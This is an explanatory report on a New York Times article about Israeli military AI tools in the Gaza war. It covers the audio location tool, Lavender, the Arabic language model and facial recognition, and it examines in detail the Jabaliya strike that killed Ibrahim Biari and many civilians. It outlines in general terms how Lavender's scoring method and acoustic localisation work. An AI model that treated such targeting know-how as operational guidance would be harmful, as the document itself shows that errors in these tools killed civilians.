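# The New York Times report of April 2025 on Israel's AI tools in the Gaza war

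## What the article reported and who its sources were

Sheera Frenkel and Natan Odenheimer's *Israel’s A.I. Experiments in Gaza War Raise Ethical Concerns* describes the artificial intelligence tools that the Israeli military built, or rushed into use, during its war in Gaza. The New York Times published it on 25 April 2025. It opens with the hunt for Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander in northern Gaza. According to the reporters' sources, officers found his approximate position with software that analysed the sound of his phone calls, and an airstrike on 31 October 2023 then killed him and many civilians. The rest of the article covers an Arabic language model, facial recognition at checkpoints and several other tools. Officials told the reporters that these technologies had sometimes led to mistaken identifications, wrongful arrests and civilian deaths.

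The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement that governed Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Israel responded with a bombing campaign and then a ground invasion. Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026, according to Ben Daniel's (2026) opinion essay *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site highly critical of the war. The ministry does not separate fighters from civilians in its count. Israeli military officials disputed its figures throughout the fighting but reportedly accepted a toll of around 70,000 in January 2026.

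The military said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. Ben Daniel retells an account from the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth of a cabinet meeting two days into the war, at which the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported 1,500 targets struck. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Ben Daniel concludes that AI closed the gap. The anecdote is good evidence that political leaders wanted more targets than the army could supply, but it doesn't show how much of the later increase came from software rather than looser rules or more staff.

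Much of the work took place in Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, which intercepts communications and is comparable to the US National Security Agency. Four Israeli officials told Frenkel and Odenheimer that AI tools were quickly cleared for use after the attack. The unit's soldiers then developed many of the tools with reservists from technology companies, through an innovation hub called The Studio.

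### The tools

The audio tool reportedly estimated a caller's location from sounds on an intercepted call. Intelligence officers used it to search for Biari and for hostages.

The Arabic model was a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to process and produce language. It powered a chatbot that analysts could use to search messages, social media posts and other Arabic material.

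Facial recognition, software that matches an image of a face to a stored identity, worked with cameras at checkpoints between northern and southern Gaza.

Lavender was a machine-learning system, which learns patterns from examples. It used a database of confirmed Hamas members to predict who else might belong to the group.

The military also improved its drones with software that recognises a moving object, such as a car or a person, and stays locked on to it. Older homing systems compared the camera image with a stored picture of the target.

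Several of these tools were already public knowledge. Frenkel had reported on facial recognition in Gaza a year earlier. According to NPR (2024), which discussed her findings, the military first used the software to look for Israeli hostages, then increasingly to look for militants, and wrongfully detained civilians whom the software had misidentified. *Israeli military reservists using expertise gained at Google, Meta and Microsoft* (2025), a joint investigation by The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, had revealed the language model seven weeks before the Times article. The main disclosure in the Times article was therefore the audio tool.

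### Lavender

Of the tools in the article, Lavender had the longest and most contested public history. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, made the system public in +972 Magazine, based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers put the error rate at roughly 10 percent. If that rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

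Frenkel and Odenheimer reported that the military used Lavender at the start of the war to help choose targets and that its predictions were imperfect. Their account is milder than one of near-total reliance.

The best technical account comes from Human Rights Watch, which drew on a presentation that Unit 8200's own head of AI and data science gave in February 2023. He described a tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes that it was either Lavender or a system with the same underlying technology. The method is positive unlabelled learning:

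1. Analysts supply a set of people whom they already believe to be militants. These are the positive examples.
2. Everyone else in the data carries no label, since nobody has established whether they are militants or civilians.
3. The algorithm looks for traits that the positive examples share, then searches for the same traits in the rest of the population.
4. Each person receives a score for suspected membership, and officers reportedly decide how high a score makes someone a target.

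A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then the commander of Unit 8200, suggests that such traits might include sharing a chat group with a suspected militant, or repeatedly changing phones or addresses. The war displaced most of Gaza's population, so a great many civilians would have changed addresses repeatedly. The threshold matters as much as the algorithm, because a lower threshold produces more targets and will usually include more people who have nothing to do with Hamas. Human Rights Watch could not see the system itself or document when or where the military used it.

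The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects much of this. Fortune (2024) reported that in April 2024 the military denied using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist. In a fuller statement from June 2024, last updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" that organises and cross-references existing intelligence. It says that being in the database is never enough to make someone a target. It also says that a human analyst has to identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer has to approve it, and an operational commander decides on the strike after weighing the expected harm to civilians in that case.

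The military's denial of April 2024 is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation. Speaking openly before the war, an officer of the unit described software that does what the military later said it did not do, and this is stronger evidence than another anonymous account would be. The statement about procedure is harder to test. Both it and the account of Abraham's officers could be accurate, because the statement describes what the rules require and the officers described what they did under pressure in the first weeks.

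### Who said what

Frenkel and Odenheimer interviewed nine American and Israeli defence officials, who spoke anonymously because the work is confidential. No single claim comes from all nine officials.

| Claim | Source given |
|---|---|
| Officers used the audio tool to find Biari | Three Israeli and American officials briefed on the events |
| Officers later refined the audio tool for hostage searches | Two Israeli officers |
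| AI tools received quick clearance after 7 October | Four Israeli officials |
| Unit 8200 and reservists developed many of the tools together | Three people with knowledge of the technologies |
| The Studio built the Arabic language model | Three Israeli officers |
| The chatbot returned wrong answers | Two Israeli intelligence officers |
| Facial recognition errors led to wrongful arrests | Two Israeli intelligence officers |
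| Use of the tools sometimes led to civilian deaths | Israeli and American officials |
| No other country had experimented as much with AI in live battle | European and American defence officials, number not given |

Three people spoke under their own names. Hadas Lorber heads the Institute for Applied Research in Responsible AI at Israel's Holon Institute of Technology and was a senior director at the Israeli National Security Council. She said the new technology gave Israel critical advantages in combat but raised "serious ethical questions". She also said that AI needs checks and balances and that humans should make the final decisions. Avi Hasson, who runs Startup Nation Central, a nonprofit that connects investors with Israeli technology companies, praised the know-how that reservists brought. Aviv Shapira founded and runs XTEND, a drone company whose main clients are the Israeli military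 and the US Department of Defense. He was the source for the information about the tracking drones.

Hasson promotes the Israeli technology sector and Shapira sells to the military, so both had reasons to present the technology as effective. Of the three, only Lorber voiced a concern about the technology, and it was a general one. None of them vouched for the reporting on the audio tool or on any particular error.

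A military spokeswoman declined to discuss specific technologies, saying they were confidential. She said in general terms that the military uses such tools lawfully and responsibly, and that it was still investigating the strike on Biari.

The reporters know who their sources are and can judge whether they had access, and agreement among three officials makes it unlikely that one of them invented the story. The admissions of error are probably more trustworthy than the praise for the tools' powers, since Israeli intelligence officers gain little by telling a foreign newspaper that their chatbot returned photographs of pipes when asked for weapons, while officials who praise a tool may want to impress allies or frighten enemies.

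Readers cannot tell whether any of the three officials behind the Biari account were also among the four who described the quick clearance, how many of the three were Israeli, or whether any of them took part in the operation. An official "briefed on" an event knows what colleagues reported about it, so all three may be repeating one internal account. Interviews also cannot establish how accurate a tool was, or whether officers would have ordered the same strike without it. Answering those questions requires test results and operational logs, and the military has published neither.

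The comparison with other countries is the article's least precise claim. Russia and Ukraine have both used AI in drones and to analyze intelligence, and Frenkel and Odenheimer gave no measure by which Israel had done more. The comparison is best read as the impression of well-placed people.

### Reception and later evidence

Israeli outlets largely presented the article as news of a military success. Ynetnews' *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages* called the technology a "game-changer" and wrote of precision and efficiency, but it also reported the misidentifications and civilian deaths. The Jerusalem Post led with the killing of Biari and the search for hostages. It added the military's November 2023 claim that the strike had killed 50 other militants, but left out the Times' civilian death count, which came from Airwars, a London-based group that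 tracks civilian casualties. Neither outlet added a new source for the audio tool.

Other outlets emphasized the ethical concerns in the headline. *Israeli AI experiments in the Gaza war raise ethical concerns* (Erekat, 2025), published in the Palestinian newspaper Al-Quds, closely summarized the Times article. The Indian magazine The Week (2025) discussed the Times article alongside an Associated Press investigation and concluded that the technology was often advancing faster than moral and legal safeguards.

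The argument intensified again in September 2026 with the release of a documentary that *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) introduced as built on soldiers' testimony. The film's title is the military's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, and its co-director, Yuval Abraham, is the journalist who revealed Lavender. The military rejected the film's claims about AI-assisted targeting, according to The Times of Israel's *Daily Briefing Sept. 14* (2026). The army chief ordered an investigation into the documentary, Middle East Monitor reported in *Israeli army chief orders investigation into documentary revealing AI-assisted Gaza strikes* (2026).

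After the dispute prompted questions about the technology, security officials told Elisha Ben Kimon (2026), for the Hebrew-language ynet report *The technology at the centre of the NAZA storm*, that the military uses various algorithms to mark targets. They insisted that at least two people examine every target before a strike, with an intelligence officer approving it first and then a commander in the operations directorate. This admission went further than the denial of April 2024, but it does not resolve the complaint of Abraham's sources, who said that humans checked very little, not that they were absent. Ben Daniel similarly argues that a signature on each strike reveals almost nothing once targets arrive by the thousand.

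Ben Kimon still relied on the Times for the statement that the tools had caused misidentifications and deaths, and his description of The Studio closely follows the newspaper's. Seventeen months after the report, Israeli coverage had added little of its own on either point.

As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no correction to the article and no specific denial of the audio tool. The October 2026 version of the military's statement on data technologies still covers only Lavender and Habsora, a system that suggests buildings and other physical objects as possible targets.

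Independent support for the article's claims varies by tool. Other reporters, using their own sources, had already described Lavender and the language model. The earlier public account of the facial recognition tool was Frenkel's own, so it adds little independent support. The claims about the audio tool still depend on the officials who spoke to the Times. Haaretz published soldiers' accounts of the Biari strike in October 2026. *Israeli soldiers’ testimonies reveal horrifying details of 2023 Jabalia massacre* (2026), published by The Palestinian Information Center, a partisan outlet, summarizes those accounts. One soldier recalled that the military knew Biari was beneath a group of large buildings but not which one. That would fit a tool that gave only an approximate location, but the summary does not mention AI.

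## How the audio tool was used to locate Ibrahim Biari

Biari commanded Hamas's battalion in Jabaliya, a refugee camp in northern Gaza. According to Ynetnews, he played a significant part in organising the attack of 7 October and was involved in a 2004 attack on the port of Ashdod that killed ten Israelis. An intelligence soldier who tracked Hamas leaders said that only weeks before the strike, the army hardly considered Biari a notable target. The soldier also said that the army knew almost nothing about Hamas at field level and had to start nearly from scratch in October 2023 to find its members. Haaretz published this testimony, and Anadolu Ajansı, Turkey's state news agency, summarised it in *İsrailli askerler, Gazze Şeridi'nde sivillerin bulunduğu binaları bombalama talimatı aldıklarını itiraf etti* (2026).

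### From intercepted calls to an approximate location

Frenkel and Odenheimer's sources said that Israeli intelligence believed Biari was hiding in the tunnels under Gaza. Officers soon intercepted his calls with other Hamas members but could not work out where he was calling from. They turned to an audio tool that Israel had developed about ten years earlier and never used in battle. To find Biari, engineers in Unit 8200 improved the tool by adding AI. It analysed sounds on his calls, such as airstrikes and sonic bombs, and gave an approximate location. Israel bombed the area on 31 October 2023, killing Biari and, according to Airwars, at least 126 civilians.

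The strike came 24 days after Hamas's attack, so the engineers had at most that long to add the AI components, and the officers had even less time to try out the result. The tool's first reported use in battle was therefore probably close to a field trial.

The officials did not explain why the usual ways of tracing a call had failed. One possible explanation is that the call used a fixed line laid through a tunnel. Investigators can often locate a mobile phone from the masts that handle its signal, but that method would not work for a fixed line.

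It is also unclear which sounds the tool relied on. Frenkel and Odenheimer write "sonic bombs", but Ynetnews writes "sonic booms", which are the shock waves of aircraft flying faster than sound. The difference would matter technically, because a bomb explodes at one place and moment, whereas a sonic boom sweeps across the ground along the aircraft's path.

The officials did not disclose what kind of model the engineers used, what recordings they trained it on, how often it was wrong, or what AI added to the older tool. Machine learning might plausibly help to detect a faint blast during a conversation, tell an airstrike from artillery fire, or match a sound to the right entry in a log of strikes. It is unknown whether it did any of these things or only did what the older software already did, but faster. The officials also did not give the size of the area that the tool marked out or describe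 what other intelligence helped to narrow it.

Biari's death is weak evidence that the tool was accurate. If the air force bombs a large enough area, it can kill a man whose estimated position was off by a street. A military speaker in Israel Hayom's *Beneath Gaza, Israel's war with Hamas has only begun* (2026) described underground strikes as largely trial and error, because attackers have "no real sense" of whether they succeeded. After a ceasefire began in January 2025, the army admitted that two other battalion commanders whose deaths it had announced were alive. A better test would be to place calls from known positions and compare the tool's estimates with those positions.

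### Why sound gives an area and not a point

A simple example shows how background noise can reveal a caller's position. It illustrates the principle and does not describe the Israeli tool.

Suppose a bomb explodes at a known place and time, and analysts can hear the blast on an intercepted call. Sound travels about 343 metres a second in air, so if the blast reaches the phone two seconds later, the caller is somewhere on a circle with a radius of about 690 metres around the explosion. A second blast in another place gives a second circle, which usually crosses the first at two points, and a third blast can show which of the two is right.

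With perfect timing, the calculated location would be a single point, but a timing error of 0.2 seconds shifts each distance by about 70 metres. The error can go either way, so each circle becomes a band about 140 metres wide. Two bands that cross at right angles overlap in a patch of nearly two hectares, or almost three football pitches. If they cross at 30 degrees, the patch is twice as large.

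Real calls would add further errors:

- Phone networks take a fraction of a second to process and carry sound. If the delay is constant, analysts can cancel it out by comparing several blasts on the same call. If it varies, they cannot.
- In a tunnel, sound may travel around bends, which makes the caller seem farther away than he is. It may also come through soil and concrete. It moves much faster through concrete than through air, so the same timing error corresponds to a greater distance.
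- Many phones and networks filter out background noise to make speech clearer, and may remove part of the very sound that analysts need.
- Analysts have to match each blast to the right explosion. By the military's own count of targets, Israel struck one every three or four minutes on average in the first five weeks. That would have supplied plenty of reference sounds, but also plenty of chances to confuse one with another.

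More calls and blasts would reduce random errors but would not remove a consistent error, such as a wrong assumption about the path the sound took through a tunnel.

### Tens and sometimes hundreds of metres

Two months before the Times article, +972 Magazine's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels* described how poorly the army could locate people underground. The investigation, conducted with Local Call, drew on accounts from 15 officers in Military Intelligence and the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, who had all taken part in operations against tunnel targets. One said that attacks covered a radius of "tens and sometimes hundreds of meters" because the army had only a vague idea of where the target was.

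In the example above, timing errors of 0.1 to 1 second would produce distance errors of about 34 to 343 metres. The match is suggestive but doesn't prove anything about the tool, because +972 Magazine did not mention audio analysis and many other kinds of incomplete intelligence could leave the same uncertainty.

The officers called the search area a "polygon", a shape on the map that probably contained the target. An air force source said crews were given a rectangle and told that an underground complex lay somewhere inside it. They then "tiled" the rectangle with bunker-buster bombs, which explode below the surface. Each bomb destroys tunnel only within a few metres, so a large polygon takes many bombs. For example, if each one covered a square ten metres across, a circle with a radius of 100 metres would need more than 300. The air force source said there were not always enough bombs and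 crews sometimes covered only half the area. An intelligence source described a strike in which commanders cut the planned 80 bombs to ten, and the target survived.

Several of the officers said the army also relied on carbon monoxide from the explosions, which can spread through a tunnel and kill people hundreds of metres away. This made an exact location less important. The military called the allegation that it uses this technique "baseless".

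+972 Magazine reported that the strike on Biari also relied on a polygon. This fits the soldier's recollection in Haaretz that the army did not know which building Biari was under. In the version published by The Palestinian Information Center, the soldier added that planners decided to bring down all the buildings above Biari's tunnel. The army therefore seems to have known which tunnel he was in, but not where along it.

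These accounts make it likely that Israel had only an approximate location for Biari, as the Times' sources said, but they do not confirm that the audio tool supplied it. A tunnel map and an informant's tip together could have led officers to the same group of buildings. Some retellings make the tool sound more precise than the officials did. Ynetnews wrote that Israel used it to "pinpoint" Biari's location, although the same article later gives only a "likely location".

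The officers also described a technological failure. The army bombed Gaza twice trying to kill Mohammed Shabana, the commander of Hamas's Rafah brigade, and he survived both times. A source involved in the operations said the first strike failed because a technological capability was not yet mature and the polygon was in the wrong place. The source did not name the capability, so it may not have been the audio tool. The case shows that the army acted on immature location technology at least once during the war, and that the error killed people above ground but did not reach Shabana, who was underground.

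### What the uncertainty meant in Jabaliya

Jabaliya was one of the most crowded places in Gaza. United Nations figures from before the war put roughly 110,000 to 116,000 registered refugees in a camp of about 1.4 square kilometres. The lower figure gives nearly 79,000 people per square kilometre. At that density, a circle with a radius of 100 metres would contain about 2,500 residents.

On 13 October Israel told the population of northern Gaza to leave, and many residents had gone by 31 October. But other displaced people had moved in, and The Palestinian Information Center reported that displaced families were sheltering in the block that Israel bombed. No reliable count exists for 31 October. As a rough comparison, one of the soldiers who spoke to Haaretz said, according to Anadolu Ajansı, that a review of high-rise buildings in an unnamed area before ground operations there found about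 a quarter of the population still at home. The last column below applies that share to Jabaliya, only to show the scale.

| Radius of uncertainty | Share of the camp's area | Residents before the war | If a quarter remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 metres | 0.6% | about 600 | about 150 |
| 100 metres | 2% | about 2,500 | about 600 |
| 200 metres | 9% | about 9,900 | about 2,500 |
| 300 metres | 20% | about 22,000 | about 5,600 |

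These are estimates of how many people lived within the area of uncertainty, not how many a strike would kill. The number of deaths depends on how much of the area the air force bombs, the type of bomb and how many people are at home. The estimates also assume that people were spread evenly, but a tall apartment building holds far more people than the street beside it.

Because the area grows with the square of the radius, a tool that halved the error would cut the number of people inside it to a quarter. That could spare many civilians if commanders used the better estimate to bomb a smaller area. They could also use it to approve strikes on people they previously could not have located at all, as they did with Biari.

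### Later use in the search for hostages

After the strike, Israeli intelligence used the audio tool together with maps and photographs of the tunnels to look for hostages. Two Israeli officers told Frenkel and Odenheimer that the tool had become more precise at locating individuals, but they gave no figures for its accuracy.

Combining the tool with tunnel maps makes sense because a map can narrow a large area to a few passages worth searching. Israel estimates that the network runs for 550 to 650 kilometres under a territory of 365 square kilometres, according to the Times of Israel's *You move things a little, and you see a whole new branch*. On average, a circle with a radius of 100 metres would contain only about 50 metres of tunnel, though the real figure varies widely from place to place.

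This method depends on an accurate map of the tunnels, however. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that Mohammed Sinwar, a Hamas leader, studied Israel's bombing of the tunnels in 2021 and then added branches to them. As a result, officers could sometimes tell which neighbourhood a commander was in but not which branch he had taken.

Locating hostages is also different from locating commanders, because the tool reportedly estimates where a call comes from and hostages were hardly free to make calls. Analysts presumably had to listen to the captors instead and then establish that the hostages were in the same place.

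The fullest later account of the search for the hostages, Israel Hayom's *The hostage detectives step out of the shadow* (2026), does not mention the tool. In it, commanders of the military's Hostages and Missing Persons Command said that about 2,000 people served in the unit over more than two years. The unit combined videos of the attack, security camera recordings, interrogations and material seized in Gaza with signals intelligence, which might have included the audio tool. In one case it followed a hostage's route from vehicle to vehicle by a distinctive piece of clothing visible even in blurry footage.

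The commanders said they could often name the tunnel or building where hostages were, but never had a precise location for every hostage. Nitzan Alon, who led the military's hostage effort, said the military had a "reasonable picture" of their whereabouts three weeks after the attack. In the Times of Israel's *Former hostage point man says Hamas faces ‘objective’ hurdles*, he explained that this information later lost its value because Hamas kept moving the hostages.

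Gaps in Israel's knowledge of where hostages were held were sometimes fatal. On 10 November 2023, ten days after the strike on Biari, the air force bombed a tunnel to kill another Hamas commander, Ahmed Ghandour, and also killed three Israeli hostages. The military said it had no indication that hostages were there, but three security sources told +972 Magazine that there had been ambiguous signs. In February 2024 the air force bombed a tunnel complex in Khan Younis while six hostages were an estimated 120 to 200 metres away. The military later judged it most likely that their captors shot them after the strike, though it thought gas from the strike might have killed them first. There is no evidence that officers used the audio tool before either strike.

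Soldiers rescued only seven of the 255 hostages, by Israel Hayom's count. No one appears to have publicly credited the audio tool with any of those rescues.

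## The strike on Jabaliya: approval, deaths and inquiry

Israel bombed Jabaliya at about 2.30 pm on 31 October 2023, four days after its ground offensive began. Intelligence officers had not worked out which building Biari was under, so commanders had to choose between waiting for better information and destroying several buildings where people were living.

### The decision

The most detailed account of that choice comes from a Haaretz report of 12 October 2026, for which Yaniv Kubovich interviewed four soldiers, two of whom described the Jabaliya strike. One, whom Haaretz calls D., said that planners selected buildings that still had people in them. He said the army did not evacuate the residents because a warning might have let Biari escape. Airwars also found no reports of a warning.

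The other soldier, A., said that military intelligence expected the strike to kill 250 to 300 civilians. According to *Haaretz* (2026), a summary in the Bosnian newspaper Oslobođenje, the decision therefore went straight to the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, who approved the strike.

According to the Palestinian Information Center's Arabic edition, one soldier recalled that they could not get a more exact position for Biari, while forces on the ground pressed for an immediate strike because he was directing the fighting against them. In this account, the wish to kill him took priority over the discussion of who else would die. A security source had given +972 Magazine a closely matching account twenty months earlier. The source said the head of the targets branch in Southern Command argued that Biari was killing soldiers at that moment and that the army had to "take him out already". Halevi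 deliberated before he approved the strike, according to the same source.

The passages on Jabaliya in summaries of the Haaretz report do not mention the audio tool or any other AI. This is only weak evidence against the Times' account, since a soldier in a strike cell could receive a location without learning how analysts had produced it.

The soldiers and officers disagreed about how important a target Biari was. A. was shocked that the army flattened crowded buildings to kill a battalion commander who had hardly counted as a target a few weeks before. An intelligence source who worked on the operation told +972 Magazine that the war had broken Hamas's chain of command, which made battalion commanders much more important in managing the fighting. Both could be right, since Biari may have mattered little in early October and much more once Israeli troops were close to Jabaliya.

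### How many deaths commanders expected

The strike went far beyond the limits for ordinary targets. In *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, Kingsley (2024) reported for The New York Times that the military leadership issued an order at 1 pm on 7 October letting mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike. In earlier Gaza wars, officers had often approved strikes only if they expected no civilian deaths. They could sometimes risk five, and rarely ten or more.

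A strike that endangered more than 100 civilians needed approval from senior generals or, in some cases, political leaders. Four officers involved in choosing targets told the Times that commanders had occasionally approved such strikes, and three of them said Biari was one of the targets.

The military denies that it expected anything like 300 deaths. The dispute intensified in September 2026, when an excerpt from the documentary "NAZA" showed an interviewee describing a strike with approval for 500 deaths. A senior officer told Ben Kimon that the figure was baseless. He said that there were several limits on civilian deaths, depending on the rank of the person approving the strike, but that none exceeded a few dozen.

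| Source | Expected or permitted civilian deaths |
|---|---|
| Kingsley, December 2024: three officers | More than 100 civilians endangered in the strike on Biari |
| +972 Magazine, February 2025: a security source | "Around 300" permitted in the strike on Biari |
| Military reply to +972 Magazine, February 2025 | Never carried out a strike expected to kill hundreds |
| Ben Kimon, September 2026: a senior officer | A few dozen at most, in any strike |
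| Haaretz, October 2026: soldier A. | 250 to 300 in the strike on Biari |
| Military reply to Haaretz, October 2026 | Not in the hundreds in the strike on Biari |

The senior officer may have been describing the standing levels and leaving out exceptions. According to the Palestinian Information Center's Arabic edition, the soldiers in Haaretz listed levels of zero, five, ten, 20 and 40 deaths, and said that anything above the set limits went to more senior commanders and ultimately to the chief of staff. "A few dozen" fairly describes a scale that ends at 40, but it would be a misleading answer to a question about the most deaths that commanders ever approved.

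That explanation doesn't cover the military's other denials, which concern actual strikes. The army told Haaretz that it had replanned the attack several times to reduce the expected harm to civilians. Perhaps A. remembered the estimate for an early plan and the army was referring to the one for the final plan. A plan with 90 expected deaths would presumably have needed senior approval too, so Halevi's involvement doesn't settle the matter.

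On balance, the testimony is more convincing than the denials. Journalists at three publications collected it over almost two years, and the sources were describing their own side's conduct. The testimony is strongest for the claim that commanders expected more than 100 deaths. The higher figure of 250 to 300 comes from one anonymous source in +972 Magazine and one in Haaretz, who could be the same person. The planning document that Halevi saw would show how many deaths commanders expected, but the military has not published it.

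Sources also recall different limits on civilian deaths for an earlier strike. On 17 October, two weeks before the Jabaliya strike, Israel killed Ayman Nofal, the commander of Hamas's Central Brigade, in the Bureij refugee camp. Two security sources told +972 Magazine that the approval allowed for up to 300 civilian deaths, while a third said 100. The magazine reported that the strike killed at least 92 civilians.

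Whatever the number was for Jabaliya, it was probably a rough one. The source in +972 Magazine called the calculation imprecise, and Kingsley's investigation explains how such estimates could go wrong. According to 17 soldiers and officials, intelligence officers routinely used a simple model:

1. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them a few city blocks in size.
2. It compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each sector with the level before the war, and from this estimated what share of the residents remained.
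3. Officers then assumed that people had left a particular building at the same rate as they had left the sector.

Suppose 200 people lived in a building before the war and phone activity in the sector fell to a quarter of its earlier level. The model would estimate that 50 people remained. If half the people still there had no power for their phones, the true number would be 100, or more if relatives from other neighbourhoods had moved in. Three officers said that the model did not account for people crowding together in wartime. It is not known whether planners used this model for the Jabaliya strike or assessed such an important target more carefully.

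### The bombs and the collapsing buildings

The Israeli military has not disclosed which bombs it dropped or how many. Airwars collected the findings of weapons experts who examined images of the site for The Guardian. The experts counted at least five craters and attributed them to JDAMs, bombs with a satellite guidance kit. The largest crater was about 12 metres across. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon munitions expert, thought a 2,000-pound bomb fitted it best. Chris Cobb-Smith, a former UN weapons inspector, agreed on the weight but could not say whether the bomb was a general-purpose bomb or a bunker buster.

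The Palestinian Information Center gives an estimate of seven tons of explosives. If that is the total weight of the bombs, it would equal about eight 2,000-pound bombs.

Garlasco explained that a bomb of this kind can burrow into the ground before it explodes, if the crew sets a delay. The explosion shakes the ground like an earthquake, and the building above collapses inward. This method is effective for reaching tunnels but very dangerous for anyone living above them.

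A Wall Street Journal analysis of satellite images, cited by +972 Magazine, found that the attack levelled at least 12 residential buildings. A spokesman for Gaza's civil defence service put the number at 20.

The military blamed the tunnels for much of this destruction. Its chief spokesman, Daniel Hagari, said an underground Hamas installation collapsed and toppled nearby buildings. Another spokesman, Jonathan Conricus, said the main strike had hit between buildings and the army did not intend for the ground to collapse. In October 2026 the army added that its investigation had found tunnels it had not known about, which brought down additional buildings. Oslobođenje reports that the army conceded in a further statement that the harm had exceeded its original estimates.

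D. contradicts the claim about intent. He said that the plan was to bring down every building above the tunnel, and a security source likewise told +972 Magazine that the attack deliberately flattened a residential block. Both accounts could be partly true if the army meant to destroy some of the buildings and tunnels missing from its maps caused others to collapse.

### Counting the dead

Estimates of the death toll range from 50 to more than 400. Most of the difference comes from when people counted and whom they included.

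| Count | Who gave it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 dead, about 150 wounded | Gaza's Health Ministry, first count on 31 October | Excludes dozens under the rubble |
| At least 100 dead | Health Ministry, later that day | An early fear, not a completed count |
| 120 dead, 280 injured | Director of the Indonesian Hospital | Casualties recorded at one hospital |
| At least 126 civilians dead | Airwars | People identified from local sources, for 31 October only |
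| About 250 civilians dead | Soldier A., in Haaretz | A later Israeli estimate |
| More than 400 dead | The Palestinian Information Center, citing Gaza's health and interior ministries | Unclear |

Airwars has the most transparent method. Its researchers searched news reports and social media for individual victims and found at least 116 names, many of them in posts by relatives. They also counted people whom a source mentioned without naming. If a post said that a man had died with "his whole family", or that children had died, but gave no number, Airwars added only two people to its minimum. If two posts might have referred to the same family members, it counted them once. Of the 126 civilians, 69 were children.

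These rules make 126 a cautious minimum. The upper estimate counts possible duplicates as separate people. It also includes seven Israeli and foreign hostages. Hamas's armed wing said they died in the bombing, but Airwars could not corroborate this. Neither estimate includes the missing. Hamas officials said on 2 November that 120 people had not yet been found.

Adding the missing to the minimum gives 246, very close to the 250 that A. remembered, but the match may be a coincidence. Israel bombed the same place again on 1 November, so some of the missing may have died in that second attack, which Airwars assesses separately. Others may already be among the names. According to the Palestinian Information Center's Arabic edition, the Israeli estimate drew partly on Hamas data that the army considered fairly plausible, so it isn't fully independent.

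The figure of more than 400 dead is probably a mistake. The hospital director told the BBC that his hospital had recorded 400 casualties, including the injured. At least one Arabic news account also gave "more than 400" as the combined number of dead and wounded. *Israel bombed Gaza's crowded Jabaliya refugee camp to kill Hamas leader underneath*, in the British-American magazine The Week, noted at the time that the Health Ministry had not separated deaths from injuries. Someone may later have reported a count of casualties as a count of deaths.

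The number of fighters among the dead is even less certain. The military first put it at "dozens" and later at 50. Airwars lists 12 to 24 combatants, but that range is only its conversion of the word "dozens" into numbers. It found some ambiguous cases among the people it named, including a man who appeared in a video with weapons and combat gear.

Hamas denied that any of its commanders was in the camp. Its spokesman Hazem Qassem said that Israel was trying to justify a "heinous crime" against civilians. The soldiers' testimony makes Hamas's account hard to accept in full. D. and A. harshly criticized the strike and had little reason to protect a cover story, yet both spoke as if Biari really was the target. They could both have been mistaken about where he was, but the army is unlikely to have invented him as a pretext.

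### The legal question

The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights expressed concern soon after the bombing that the strikes on Jabaliya might be "disproportionate attacks that could amount to war crimes".

Under the laws of war, an officer who approves an airstrike must conclude that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the military advantage, and must take all feasible precautions. The test depends on what commanders knew beforehand, so the dispute over expected deaths matters. If Halevi approved a plan with 300 expected deaths, the attack could be challenged even if nobody had died. The case against him would be weaker if he approved one with 40 and unknown tunnels caused a collapse that killed more people, though investigators could still ask whether he should have foreseen it.

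The law doesn't specify how many civilian deaths are excessive, and Kingsley notes that this leaves officers wide discretion. Nadav Weiman, who heads Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimonies, argues that an army can't approve 300 possible deaths for one battalion commander and still claim to be protecting civilians. Suhad Bishara, legal director of the human rights organisation Adalah, told +972 Magazine that the prohibition on disproportionate attacks applies even more strongly if the army doesn't know exactly where its target is.

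Israel's main answer is that Hamas fights from beneath residential areas. All 15 intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine, including those very critical of Israeli policy, agreed that Hamas built its tunnels so that commanders could do this. Hamas denies the claim. Experts in international law told the magazine that Israel would have to protect the civilians above the tunnels in any case.

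The other answer is that Israel had told people to leave. On the day of the strike, the military spokesman Richard Hecht told CNN that the army had been urging civilians for days to move south, and he called the harm to those who remained a "tragedy of war". A general instruction to leave does not make those who stay legitimate targets. It could count as a precaution, but planners who chose buildings for what lay beneath them and knew that people were still inside also knew how far it had failed.

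### AI or human decisions

At least four things contributed to the deaths: uncertainty about Biari's position, his being underground, the heavy bombs, and the number of civilian deaths commanders were willing to accept.

The uncertainty probably made a large difference to the death toll. If the minimum of 126 deaths were spread evenly over the 12 buildings, about ten or eleven people would have died in each. A strike on one building might therefore have killed a dozen people, or several dozen if the neighbouring buildings had also collapsed. Even with an exact location, the attack would not have been safe for the people above, because of the tunnel and the bombs.

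But uncertainty leads to civilian deaths only if someone decides to bomb despite it. The usual limit of 20 deaths would have ruled out the strike as planned, regardless of how the army had found Biari. Commanders could have waited, but the testimony suggests that they discussed the harm and decided not to wait.

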